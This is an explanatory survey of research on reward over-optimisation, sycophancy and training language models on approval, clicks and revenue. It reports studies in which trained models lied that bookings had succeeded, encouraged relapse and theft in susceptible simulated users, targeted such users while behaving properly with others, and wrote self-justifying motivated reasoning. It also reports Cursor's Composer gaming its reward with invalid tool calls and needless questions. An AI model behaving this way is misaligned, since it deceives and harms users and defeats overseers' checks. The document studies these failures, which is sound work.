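In the laboratory, researchers can find the point where optimisation starts to hurt users by using one reward model in place of human judgements and training a second to imitate it. They train the policy on the second model's scores and use the first model's scores to check whether the policy has really improved. These experiments use ordinary RLHF without clicks or commissions, so they measure how well a learned proxy keeps matching its target as optimisation increases, not the effects of optimising for a commercial metric.

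*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for later measurements. Getting people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. It had 6 billion weights and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The gold model scored pairs of responses, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

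One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidate answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a remark about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions vary like this, and a clear pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

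### Where the peak comes

On average, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps going up. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The gold score is in units of its standard deviation, and the starting policy scores 0. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ is how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and $b$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers guessed the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

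The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when $d = 2$, a KL of 4. Best-of-n selection has a KL of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 147 candidates. The gain falls to 0.75 by 22,000 candidates and to zero by 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

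Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly changed, so the peak was higher and came at a larger KL. In the best-of-n example, halving $b$ would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL at which it occurs.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL.

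Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because the policy moves towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy's scores doesn't explain the decline, because it would only slow the rise.

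### What later work confirmed and revised

These experiments used older models from the GPT-3 family. More recent work has mostly confirmed the curve and clarified what determines its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. Under either logarithmic formula, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square-root formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

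Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so 500 times as much data would justify about 6 more units of KL. A company with little feedback should therefore stop optimizing much earlier than one with a lot. The trend held when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of the labels. But the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy, so the result still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

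Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, as was done with the sales agent Javo. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traced the damage to errors in scoring the best responses. When the proxy mis-scored high-quality responses, results could look acceptable at a small KL, but the win rate collapsed as KL grew. A proxy that ranked the best responses correctly was good enough to guide training, even if it ranked the worst ones in reverse order. A reward model's average accuracy can therefore be misleading, because it is based mostly on responses the trained policy will no longer give.

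*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which the true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. It can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on which responses the proxy gets wrong, and a proxy that scored every response too high by the same amount would do no harm.

### Length, confidence and agreement

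The best-known recurring error in reward models is a bias towards long answers. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward correlates strongly with length and that reinforcement learning consistently produces longer outputs. In the 2024 study of the direct methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

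*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering. Wang and colleagues also list formatting as a feature that wins undeserved approval. All of these features are easier for a model to produce than a better answer.

For advice, the most worrying bias is towards agreement, because it can lead to *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's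 beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

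Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n selection made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

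Later work makes human preferences look less uniformly biased. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets using a grader that considered whether the user was right. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreement was appropriate.

Removing flattery from the training data may not prevent sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model became more sycophantic after training on pairs that mostly penalised sycophancy. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. Changing which two models wrote the preferred and rejected responses was enough to produce the effect. A developer reading the pairs would probably have found nothing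 wrong with them.

### How a small bias towards agreement grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation turns a bias in the reward into a change in behaviour. They use the same covariance formula that gives the change in users' benefit, but replace benefit with a measure of agreement with a user's false belief. Under light optimisation, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

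The same biased reward does far more harm on questions where the starting model is undecided. If agreement earns the same 0.1 bonus as the commission did, with the same penalty weight of 0.1, a model that agrees with a false belief half the time will rise to 73%, but one that agrees 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%.

Under stronger optimisation, a few answers that agree with the user and have extremely high scores can dominate the model's output, as the pushy answers did, even if corrections score higher on average. In the paper's experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

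Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, so the model stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. But a developer needs some way to tell when users are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would also make the model contradict users who are right.

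### Wrong answers that convince people

Sycophantic answers affirm a belief the user already holds. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing to people with no stake in them. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while correctness barely changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

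The trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories. The programs passed the simple tests that a hurried checker would write but failed on harder cases.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in this experiment. The reward models never received the stories, so they had no way to reward correct answers. The policy received stories cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. When they used full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did this for only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also found cut-off text in the programming task but did not retrain that model.

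The original percentages are therefore poor evidence about well-run RLHF, but they may be more informative about rewards that can't depend on whether an answer is correct. A shopper's thumbs-up for headphones they haven't worn yet is fairly close to such a reward. Chandna and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback from paid annotators, which they studied, from feedback from users, and they accept that optimising for user feedback has already misled people.

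### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of its answers, but not for being right. As this proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is chance level, to 7.2%.

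After training, only 10.9% of the model's responses ended with a usable "yes" or "no", down from 90% before. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (pieces of words), but the reward was higher for responses longer than that, so the text filled the available space and often left no room for the final line. It is unclear how much of the drop came from a learned habit of not committing to an answer and how much came from the cut-off. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers.

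This was one training run with a deliberately crude, hand-written reward, so it can't show how often the problem occurs with a learned reward model. It does show that accuracy can fall when the policy has moved very little. Between steps 15 and 45, KL rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007, while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. Accuracy did not rise before it fell in this run.

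The researchers' warning score, meant to detect answers that look more expert than they are, also failed. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

### What the usual remedies achieved

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like *early stopping*, or ending training before the true reward declines. The gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Stopping early can still prevent most of the harm, and a well-chosen penalty turned a large loss into a small gain in the language model test by Laidlaw and colleagues. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training was stable with a KL penalty but over-optimised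 with an alternative that rewards variety. With that alternative, a KL distance that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 and 6.9 billion weights coincided with severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion, so developers can't rely on a single safe KL limit for every model.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), models trained on preference pairs with several methods performed best on a summarisation task after only 30–40% of the data, then got worse. The study identified the best stopping point using a gold reward model, which companies don't have.

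Lambert describes a cheaper check from a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues. They split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained the policy on one reward model and used the other to score its outputs. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. This check detects errors specific to one half of the data, but not a preference for flattery shared by raters in both halves.

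Reward-model ensembles have a similar weakness. Monteiro Paes and colleagues review two sets of tests. Coste and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that some ways of combining them work better than others. Hacking persisted when the models shared errors, a problem Eisenstein and colleagues call "herding".

Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances $d$ add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into $k$ rounds of this kind raises the final gold score by $b\,d\ln k$. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) proposes auditing instead. A gold model checks answers during training and penalizes the policy for proxy reward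 that their true quality doesn't justify. Frequent audits reduce this unearned reward. A company would have to use experts for the audits or check answers against outcomes it can verify.

### The gold standard is a proxy too

A gold reward model makes over-optimisation measurable, but it can inherit its raters' biases. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human comparisons, so if the raters favoured agreeable answers, a policy that became more agreeable could count as improved. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. As an example of the second gap, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

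Even a measure based on correct answers can hide a failure. Sahoo and Shenk's "true reward" was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so guessing and not answering both averaged zero. Based on the reported accuracies, this reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04, while the share of questions answered correctly fell by 43 percentage points.

Meta's heart predictor has both of the gaps that Gao and colleagues describe, one between predicted and actual hearts and another between hearts and good advice. A larger predictor trained on more data could narrow the first gap, and training could then go further before the number of hearts stopped rising. But it would not narrow the second, so users might start getting worse advice long before the number of hearts fell.

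## Training on simulated users, buyers and audiences

Testing whether training on approval leads to bad advice could mean letting a model repeatedly mislead real people. Researchers have therefore used one language model to simulate the user, buyer or voter, and trained another on its reactions.

### Approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used four settings:

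| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with something like gambling or anger and wants permission to give in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
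| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.

Bradley–Terry comparisons need two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up belongs to a single response. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, can learn from single ratings. Its name honours two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each rated response, KTO calculates how much likelier the policy has made it than a reference model would:

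$$h = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

It compares $h$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the policy has moved on average. Training raises $\sigma(h - z)$ for a thumbs-up and $\sigma(z - h)$ for a thumbs-down, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. This makes responses that users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely. A response has less effect on training once its probability has moved far in the intended direction. After each pass, the updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

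Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction described a plan to take medicines from work and sell them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised the pharmacist to watch the inventory closely.

The experiment tests whether training would lead the model to exploit flaws in the simulated users' judgement. That outcome was not certain, because KTO can reinforce only replies that the model already produces, and the best-rated replies often went directly against its safety training. The researchers wrote the flaws into the simulation, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would reward such replies.

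The booking setting is the most convincing, because users who can't see the error message will be pleased to hear that their flight is booked. They would discover the lie at the airport at the latest, so a company that measured approval only after the trip would not reward it. The advice setting is the least convincing, because users who went ahead with the harmful act had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher, which the researchers call unrealistic.

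### Harm aimed at a few users

Many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot and the others as independent.

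Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A company that read a random sample of its chats could easily miss this, because only about two in every 100 conversations would involve a susceptible user.

The word "gullible" may have made susceptible users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues. When the only cue was that susceptible users liked red and others liked blue, the model learned to target them even faster. The researchers suspect that "gullible" had made it more careful. With no notes and only subtle hints in the messages, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but did so easily after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Because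 half the users in these follow-up experiments were susceptible, it remains unclear whether a model could identify such users from subtle cues if they made up only 2% of the total.

The way the experiment selects training examples may give small groups a large influence. The published algorithm pools all conversations and keeps the 6.25% with the highest ratings as positive examples. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples. Real feedback could be skewed in the same way, because users give hearts and similar reactions so rarely that a few enthusiastic users could have a disproportionate influence.

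### Remedies that failed and tests that missed it

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In one version, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation above 2. In another, the researchers used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly better than the others.

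In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the seriously harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them, plausibly because mild encouragement earned better ratings than none and the model extrapolated from that difference. In the booking setting, the filter stopped false claims that bookings had succeeded, but the model switched to asking whether the user really wanted to make the trip. The filter often let this through, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's errors and listed hiding those errors as an example of deception.

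The same filter might reduce harm more when applied to live replies than to training data. In the therapy and political settings, conversations that passed it were much less harmful than the model's average output. It would still miss the subtler steering in the other two settings.

The researchers ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a toxicity test, but these often showed no change after training, so they gave little warning. For the therapy model with 2% susceptible users, the tests found no difference at all. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the therapy behaviour largely in place.

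The tests probably missed the behaviour because they lacked the cues that trigger it. The model hadn't just learned something narrow, since the behaviour carried over to new topics and a model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. A language-model judge could recognise the overt cases, but only in conversations like those used in training, which an outside evaluator usually won't have.

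### What the model wrote in its scratchpad

The researchers also told a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, which it had not done during training. One test user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described the man as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then encouraged him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him against relapsing.

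The scratchpads rarely contained openly selfish reasoning. They nearly always contained reasoning that presented harmful advice as good for the user, even if that meant misreading the facts. Many included plans to manipulate or deceive, supposedly for the user's benefit. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A developer who believed the stated motive would therefore learn little about the ratings that had produced the behaviour.

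This evidence is qualitative, and the instructions were extreme. The researchers told the model to keep questioning its own motives until it reached the root, because milder instructions had produced vague answers. The instructions may therefore have produced some of the elaborate motives. The researchers also acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

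Unlike an assistant whose reply is rated on its own with a thumbs-up, a seller usually has to beat other sellers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this competition with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source text.

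For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom chose the message they preferred. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the one most characters chose, including the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each character thought of both messages, so it can still learn from the losing one, such as which detail put a buyer off.

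This is very light optimisation. A model that perfectly imitated the better of two messages would have a KL divergence of about 0.19 from its starting point and would beat the original model at most two thirds of the time. The actual win rates were lower. With text feedback, they averaged 53% in sales, 54% in elections and 55% on social media across the two models.

El and Zou report these results as excess win rates, or percentage points above 50%. The abstract describes the sales result as a "6.3% increase in sales", but this means Llama's new pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with its old ones. Nothing was sold, and the figure can't be converted into extra sales.

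The abstract also combines results from different training runs. The 6.3 figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from Llama after text feedback. After rejection fine-tuning, the rise was 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases in disinformation and populism from a Qwen run in which the gain was 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run, Qwen with text feedback.

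### How much the harmful content increased

GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged:

| Content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
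| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and content, but some of the increases were tiny. Misrepresentation by Llama rose 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 of 1,024 sales pitches. The researchers ran the check three times, and in two of those runs GPT-4o flagged exactly the same share before and after training.

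El and Zou repeated their tests with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained model had no information about either audience, so its rates should have been the same both times, and any difference gives a measure of the noise. Before training, Llama's rate for social media disinformation was 7.78% in the original experiment and 5.86% in the repeat. That gap of 1.9 points is larger than all but five of the increases in the table: three of the four for populism and both for Qwen's social media disinformation.

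The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is too large to dismiss as chance. With text feedback, it rose from about 17 posts to 49 in the first experiment and from 2.70% to 4.79% in the repeat. With rejection fine-tuning, the rate fell slightly in the repeat. Llama's rate fell with both methods in both experiments, so even Qwen's increase doesn't show that competition for readers generally makes models less accurate.

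With the second audience, misrepresentation and populism still rose for both models. Llama's misrepresentation rate went from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, a clearer increase than in the original experiment. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the rises in populism and misrepresentation are robust, but that the other effects depend more on the audience.

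The labels also cover some fairly mild behaviour. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source, so a correct figure from the model's memory would count too. In one example, a post gave a death toll of 80 when the source reported at least 78. Populism included phrases such as "fight for the people", which are common in campaigns and need not be false. The clearest deception was a pitch for a watch case that promised soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Human judgements matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 messages for each of four labels, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

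The changes are also hard to attribute to competition alone. El and Zou compared the trained models with the original ones, but not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing. Adding a control with random messages would take little compute, since a training run took one or two hours on one processor.

### Whether real buyers agreed

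El and Zou tested one of the sales results on people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated buyers had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

This is good evidence that the sales gain was not just a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but the reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty. It treats the choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. Those people judged how persuasive the descriptions were but not whether they were honest, so the test supports the claim that training on simulated buyers can make real people more likely to buy, but not that it does so through deception.

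Real shoppers might also penalize some of the made-up details that simulated shoppers rewarded. The simulated audience saw only the two messages, so making up a detail carried no risk. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may notice a fabrication. A real customer who expected silicone and received hard plastic could return the case, and the pitch would get no credit for that sale if the company excluded refunded sales.

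### Training directly on advertising revenue

In these experiments, a preference for one product over another could arise only if the audience liked it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, put advertisers' money into the reward. The researchers work for Alibaba's shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. Their model, based on Qwen3-4B, receives a question, a profile of the user, 100 ads and the amount each advertiser will pay for a click. It then writes an answer with some of the ads worked into the text. The reward for an answer is

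$$\sum_i b_i \hat f_i \;-\; 10N^2 \;-\; 500 \times [\text{formatting error}]$$

where $b_i$ is an advertiser's bid, $\hat f_i$ is the predicted chance of a click on its ad, and $N$ is the number of ads in the answer. The first term is expected revenue. The second is the main protection for the user. It charges 10 points for the first ad, another 30 for the second and another 50 for the third, so a third ad is worthwhile only if it adds more than 50 in expected revenue.

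For each question, the model wrote five answers, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to any that scored at least ten points lower. Another copy of Qwen3-4B simulated the user and chose which ads to click. The researchers refitted the click predictor on these choices after every round to keep it current as the model's answers changed.

Average revenue per question rose from 70.37 to 170.86. The model now inserted fewer but higher-paying ads, 2.44 per answer instead of 4.42. Bids ranged from 1 to 100 and averaged about 50, but the average click brought in 91.84. In this simulation, advertisers could therefore improve their chance of being recommended by bidding more.

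The model's instructions stated from the start that a click would earn revenue in proportion to the bid. Higher bids brought an ad no more clicks before training, but consistently brought more after three rounds of it. For this small model, training produced a commercial preference that the prompt alone had not. A version trained directly on the simulated clicks raised revenue from 66.2 to 169.7 with 100 ads it had never seen. It had learned a general rule for using bids rather than a preference for particular brands, so an advertiser could exploit it with any product.

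The result matches the exponential formula for optimal training, in which a commission multiplies the odds of a recommendation. Zhao and colleagues prove that raising an ad's bid never lowers its expected clicks if the model is optimally trained. As the bid rises, expected clicks increase at a rate equal to the variance in the ad's chance of a click across the model's possible answers, divided by $\beta$. A higher bid therefore has little effect if the ad is about equally likely to be clicked in every plausible answer, and more effect if that chance varies greatly between answers.

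Users may also have gained from more relevant ads. When a user asked about nourishing soups for children and elderly people, the original model advertised a sofa, while the trained one advertised a vitamin supplement. The share of ads that the simulated user clicked rose from 44% to 76%. But a user who clicks on an ad for a supplement doesn't necessarily need one. The reward didn't account for accuracy, price or whether the product was a good choice, though the researchers say it could. They didn't measure the quality of the advice separately, so it's unclear from their results whether users ended up better or worse off.

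The simulated clicks also matched human judgment imperfectly. The simulated user agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 75.3% of 703 ads, whereas the annotators agreed unanimously on 95.3%. Real clicks are a noisier signal still. Jiang and colleagues, who trained Meta's ad-writing model on them, report that their reward model picked the better of two unseen ads only about 57% of the time. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how quickly a model can learn from commercial feedback, although a large company can compensate for the noise with far more data.

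Other researchers think that revenue and usefulness can rise together. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 58,999 answers containing ads, with separate scores for the user and the advertiser. Fine-tuning on the best examples improved both scores. But the user score covers relevance and coherence, so a relevant, well-written recommendation of an overpriced product could still score well.

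Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, describe a system that doesn't train on revenue to write its answers. It writes an answer without ads, then inserts finished, marked ads between the sentences. Advertisers can pay for a place in the answer but can't change what the model recommends. However, the ads can't adapt to the conversation, unlike those Zhao and colleagues were trying to produce.

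### How far the results carry over

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected training on approval to produce harmful behaviour, so their results are weak evidence of how often it would emerge in ordinary use. They reply that they wanted to show only that it can emerge in plausible settings. The result with 2% of users strengthens this defence, because only a few people need to give flawed ratings. Williams and colleagues also cite the human experiment by Wen and colleagues as support, but critics later found serious faults in that experiment.

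The small size of the models is a weaker objection to the user feedback experiment. Williams and colleagues found the same increase in harmful behaviour in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. They argue that better training methods would find harmful strategies more effectively. Such methods would probably increase the reward more, but larger models may also have more robust safety training, and all the models tested are far less capable than today's leading assistants. In *LLM-Auction*, a more capable model helped the advertiser. After a lighter form of training, revenue was 138.2 with a 4-billion-weight model and 236.9 with a 30-billion-weight model.

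The experiments also provide little evidence about return visits. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two turns. We therefore still have to rely mostly on theory and data from real products to judge whether a model would learn to keep a user coming back over many visits.

Newer studies offer related evidence but don't repeat either experiment. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that training agents for financial gain could lead them to behave this way in real use. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents competing for contracts, including GPT-5, often deceived without permission, even before further training. Explicit permission made deception more frequent but didn't improve their win rates. A strong model may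 therefore already be deceptive when it starts a sales task, so a fair test has to measure its deception before adding a commercial reward.

There is a similar dispute about sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before a model learns from preferences. This fits the political setting, where Llama agreed with users a great deal from the start. But the paper's evidence is about the usual training sequence, in which annotators supply the preference data. In the therapy setting, a model that had almost always given proper advice began to encourage drug use and theft after training on users' approval, so its earlier training can't fully explain the change.

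## Company trials on live user signals

Simulated users react the way researchers set them up to react. Evidence about real users' reactions has to come from companies that train on their own customers' behaviour, and several have published results.

These companies choose what to publish. They had already noticed and fixed most of the failures they describe, and no company directly measured whether users were better off in the long run. Their trials are good evidence of what training on user signals can do to a model, but weak evidence of how often the training goes wrong.

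### Programmers who accept or reject code

User signals should work best where users can judge the product for themselves, as programmers nearly can. Jackson and colleagues trained a version of Cursor's Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions. It makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain for programmers was fewer interruptions. That is probably a real benefit, although Cursor published no measure of how quickly or how well people worked.

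Cursor's results for Composer 1.5 are smaller. In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may also reduce complaints, so the drop in dissatisfied messages does not necessarily mean the code improved.

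Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to read a file or run a command, for example, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so these attempts could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other trick was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so putting off a risky edit with a question avoided any penalty for bad code. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

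Both tricks rely on the arithmetic that makes Tab work. Suppose a good edit scores 1 and a bad one −1. If Composer has a 40% chance of getting an edit right, editing scores −0.2 on average, so any action that isn't scored is a better choice. Tab's designers wanted this effect and gave showing no suggestion a score of 0, but they created it by accident in Composer. A company that trains on user reactions has to decide how to score every outcome that gets no reaction, including outcomes it hasn't thought of.

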